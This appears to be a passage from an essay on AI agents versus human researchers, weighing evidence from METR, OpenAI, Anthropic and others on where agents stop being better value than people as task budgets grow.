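The update added tasks that take people far longer than the old ones. Models did somewhat worse on more expensive tasks. If people's results didn't weaken in the same way, this would fit a crossing point, with agents losing ground to people as tasks get more expensive. But expensive tasks may also differ from cheap ones in other ways, such as how clear the instructions are, and the models' lower success rate doesn't show how people would do with the same money.

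Models were also weaker at judgement, especially where feedback was slow or unclear. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of the tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and METR's staff considered none useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

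A likely reason is how developers train these models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It's harder to use when success is vaguely defined or takes a long time to confirm, as with choosing a research direction.

Different kinds of task may have different crossing points, which move at different speeds. On tasks like those in RE-Bench, where an agent can score its own work within minutes, the crossing point could move quickly toward longer time budgets. On a project that depends on picking a good question, people might lead throughout, even if they take as long as an agent to write the code.

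### A faster training script and two rejected papers

Agents can get far ahead of people when the goal is clear. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had made a piece of training code run about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

A fourfold speed-up is two doublings, and a 52-fold speed-up is about 5.7. If every doubling took people the same time, they would need 11 to 23 hours to reach a 52-fold speed-up. If each doubling took twice as long as the one before, they would need 68 to 136 hours. They might also run out of ideas and never reach it. The result is strong evidence that the model can beat a day's work by a skilled person on this task, but it does not show whether the crossing point has moved to a few days of human work, moved much further or disappeared.

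The size of the speed-up also depends on the starting code, which must have been at least 52 times slower than it could have been. On NanoGPT, where contestants had already used many of the known techniques, METR's best agent gained only about 1.5%.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on tasks with no running time to reduce. They gave agents using Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome.

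A larger budget probably wouldn't have made these projects succeed, since both agents left more than half of their money for model calls unspent. The agents could write and run the code, but they stopped before producing research the authors would accept.

Two projects are too few to show how often this happens, and the authors had already spent time on their own answers, which may have made them harder to satisfy. The test also had no human team working with the same budget, so it can't show where a crossing point is. Still, it does make Anthropic's result a poor guide to research as a whole, because a 52-fold speed-up shows how well an agent can improve code once someone has decided what to improve.

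### Agents on real research tasks

Data from inside OpenAI suggest that agents are improving at longer tasks, though from a lower starting point than METR's horizons would suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often its agents complete research tasks on their own:

| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

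In March, agents succeeded a little over half as often on the longer tasks as on the shorter ones. By October, they succeeded about three-quarters as often. If that pattern held for much longer tasks, it would suggest that the crossing point is moving outward. But the estimates cover only tasks of up to eight hours, and they don't show how much agents would gain from extra time.

Success also varied a lot with the type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. The averages could therefore rise or fall if researchers handed over different kinds of tasks, even if the agents stayed the same.

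Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from OpenAI and Google show that real work is much messier than METR's tests and that agents are much less capable at it. He notes that the length of task OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. The October figures support his claim that agents are less capable at real work. Agents succeeded on slightly under half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so their 50% horizon on this work was probably around three hours or less. METR had already estimated a 50% horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February.

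Agents are still improving at real work despite the gap in levels, and their success rate on the longer tasks rose more than two and a half times in seven months. But because of the gap, a horizon measured on METR's tasks doesn't show that a lab could hand over its own projects of the same length. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reached a similar conclusion about work at the research organisation Epoch AI. None of the six models tested met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that led its index of AI capabilities.

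OpenAI's researchers nevertheless use agents a great deal. In October, the median researcher's daily use would have cost $2,400 at OpenAI's customer prices, up 62% from September. At METR's rate of $150 an hour, $2,400 would pay for 16 hours of human labour. Use by the researcher at the 90th percentile would have cost $23,000 a day.

The crossing point could still be lower than that, because a researcher who spends $23,000 in a day could be running 230 jobs at $100 each. The agent might be better value than a person on every one of those jobs, even if people would overtake it at $500. Total spending can grow because researchers find more small jobs for agents, even if the crossing point on each job stays the same. The figures also use list prices, which may be well above what it costs OpenAI to run its own models.

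### People who work with agents

Comparing agents with people leaves out researchers who use agents as assistants. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports results from a pilot study in which people sped up a finetuning script with AI help. METR randomly assigned participants to Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and counted only active human time towards the eight hours.

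People working with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment helps because more skilled participants might otherwise have chosen the newer model. But the study was a pilot of a new method on one task, and METR published it as a research note, which gets less review than its full reports.

The 1.8 figure also compares two models. Everyone in the pilot worked with AI, so the figure can't show how much either model helped compared with no AI. The reported comparison also didn't include agents working alone, so it doesn't show what the people added.

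Teams of people and agents make it harder to define a crossing point because each side can make up for the other's weaknesses. An agent can try a change in minutes that would take a person an hour to write. A person who sees the agent adjusting the same setting for the tenth time can tell it to try something else. The team might improve quickly at first, as agents do, and keep improving for as long as people do. Its curve could stay above both the human curve and the agent curve, and the budget at which those two cross would then matter little to anyone deciding how to do the work.

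The choice of budget also becomes less obvious. Active human time excludes time when the agent works unattended. An agent that needs little supervision could use many hours of computing for each hour of human attention, so the team's progress would look fast when plotted against human hours but slow against dollars.

Better agents can move the crossing point to a smaller budget if the people they are compared with use them too. Suppose a new assistant made NanoGPT contributors 1.8 times as productive and cost almost nothing. Each 1% improvement would then cost about $1,400 in labour instead of $2,500, and people could match Opus 4.8's whole gain of 1.5% for about $2,100. Opus 4.8's expenditure horizon would therefore fall from $3,300 to at most about $2,100, even though its own performance had not changed.

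RE-Bench already had a milder version of this problem, because its experts could use the language models of 2024. If METR repeated the experiment with experts who used the latest agents, the human curve would probably rise as well. To find out whether the crossing point has moved, researchers therefore have to choose between comparing new agents with people who use the old tools, the new tools, or no AI, and each comparison could give a different answer.

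### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers a whole company instead of a single task. METR had access to internal data and interviewed staff. In passages quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, METR estimates that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

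METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to the use of AI, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considers this figure very uncertain. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers.

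Even the unredacted scores can be interpreted differently, according to an objection by Toby Ord reported by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Ord argues that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and that such a run usually gives a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, he finds that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast. Defenders of METR's estimate reply that it also depends on the redacted evidence, which METR says made the higher figure more convincing.

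The study doesn't locate a crossing point, because it doesn't compare agents and people on the same tasks at the same budgets. A company could speed up a lot without any change in who does better at large budgets. For example, if agents did 47% of the work almost instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the company would work 1.9 times as fast, even if that 47% consisted entirely of small jobs on which agents already had the advantage.

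The study provides more evidence on whether the crossing point has disappeared. METR found no highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training, and staff said that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting people. If agents gave better returns than people at every budget, Anthropic would have a strong incentive to let them run large parts of that work alone. It might still hold back for safety reasons or because its staff don't yet trust the results, so the lack of such contributions doesn't prove that agents would fall behind. METR also saw some signs that fully autonomous work would play a larger role soon.
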